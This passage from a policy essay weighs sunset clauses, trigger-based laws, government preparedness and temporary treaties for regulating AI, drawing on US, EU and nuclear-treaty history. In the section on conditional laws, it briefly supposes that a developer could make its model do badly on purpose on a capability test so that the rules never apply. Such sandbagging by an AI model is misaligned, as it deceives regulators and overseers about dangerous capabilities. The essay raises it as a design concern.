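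Research on sunset clauses is not very encouraging either. From 1976, about three dozen American states adopted laws that would close public agencies unless legislators renewed them. A 1990 survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a third of these states had repealed or suspended their laws. Reviews took a lot of time, and legislators closed few important agencies. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues that expiring tax breaks help politicians raise money, because the beneficiaries have to lobby again before each deadline. AI companies that rely on a temporary exemption would have the same reason to keep paying.

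A sunset clause works better if someone independent has to publish an evaluation well before the law expires. It also helps if legislators can easily pass an amended version, so they don't have to choose between renewing the old law and letting it lapse.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

A conditional law takes effect only when something measurable happens. For example, a legislature might pass strict security rules today that apply only once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without help. This postpones the costs until there is evidence that the rule is needed, and it lowers *q*, because the legislature doesn't have to assemble a new majority when the danger arrives.

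The United States has had a law of this kind since 1970. When unemployment in a state rises past a set level, workers who have used up their ordinary benefits can get extra weeks of benefits. The law works because unemployment statistics are frequent, fairly reliable and hard to manipulate. A similar law could pay for retraining when the share of young people in work falls below some level. But legislators can change a trigger as easily as any other rule. In 1981, as a recession was beginning, Congress made the trigger for extra unemployment benefits harder to reach.

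Leicht doubts that conditional laws would work for dangerous AI capabilities. If the trigger is the opinion of an expert panel, companies won't know when the rules will apply to them. If the trigger is a score on a particular test, a developer could make its model do badly on purpose. He also thinks politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing for years.

The EU recently rejected a conditional rule. The Commission first proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties should start once technical standards and other support were ready, with a latest possible date in case they never were. The final Omnibus set fixed dates instead. This lets companies plan, which they can't do when the start depends on an announcement that may come in six months or in two years.

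A trigger can also become outdated before anyone reaches it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind its R1 system. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but it suggests how quickly a cost threshold written into a statute can become obsolete.

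One proposal is to let a regulatory agency define which models the law covers, since an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature. This makes the law easier to correct but less democratic, and American courts have been limiting how much power Congress can hand to agencies. An agency also can't change what is written into the law itself. The EU's AI Act leaves the list of the riskiest models largely to the AI Office, but the Act attaches duties to models rather than to companies, so it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and taken on the duties that come with it.

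### Preparing to regulate

More broadly, Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, and that governments would need years to build the capacity to respond. They therefore want governments to collect confidential reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, hire experts and help companies guard their models against theft.

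In the example, this would help a legislature learn the truth sooner and act on it faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes many of the same items, even though they expect a very different future. A government that can't decide who is right about AI could start with the items on both lists.

The proposal is radical mainly in how much it would have governments spend. Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify the cost many times over. They exclude measures that would probably do more harm than good. But with stakes this large, their argument justifies almost any harmless project, so it doesn't help a government decide which to fund first.

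Governments can also lose capacity faster than they can repeal a statute. The government abandoned the reporting rule for those five or so companies after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Even a well-informed government can fail to act. If a Senate minority blocks a bill, knowing more about the danger may not produce the votes needed to pass it, so preparation reduces only part of *q*.

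A government could also misuse what it has built. Winter and Bullock decided not to recommend wider emergency powers, partly because the Department of War had appeared to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries. They recognise that a government might need wider powers in a real emergency.

They apply the same reasoning to preemption. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so if it blocked state AI laws before deciding on federal ones, it probably wouldn't lift the block soon. They think Congress should wait to see which state laws cause problems and then override those.

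### Agreements that are meant to be temporary

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that any major new law, constitution, treaty or institution should have a sunset clause, so that it lapses after a period such as 20 years unless people reauthorise it. He thinks this is especially important for questions we don't yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights to give AI systems or how to share out resources in space.

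Thomas Jefferson had a similar idea in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire within that time, because the dead shouldn't bind the living. James Madison replied that people would not know whether their property was safe as each deadline approached, and that factions would fight over what came next.

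Nineteen years may be far too long if AI speeds everything up. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world has done a certain amount of computing. Suppose the limit is 20 times the amount done in the law's first year. If computing stays level, the law lasts 20 years, but if it doubles every year, the law expires during its fifth year. But somebody would have to measure the world's computing, and a country could hide some of it.

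His example of success is Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the US-led project because they weren't committing to its terms permanently.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, began as a temporary commitment for much the same reason. Countries without nuclear weapons had to promise not to acquire them, and several, including Italy and West Germany, didn't want to make that promise permanent. The treaty therefore set an initial term of 25 years, after which its members would hold a conference on extending it.

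At that conference, in May 1995, some countries wanted to renew the treaty for a series of 25-year terms, so that they could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm. The members instead extended it indefinitely, without a vote. In return the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. They did, but the test ban treaty has never come into force, and the other countries can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty run out.

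Most people would say that making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent was a good decision, since far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many experts feared in the 1960s. But the treaty also shows that a time limit can persuade countries to join an agreement without keeping it temporary. Under its terms, the 1995 conference could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but could not let it lapse. If negotiators want an AI treaty to stay temporary, they would have to make it expire unless its members renew it, and accept that a ban on something dangerous might then expire too.
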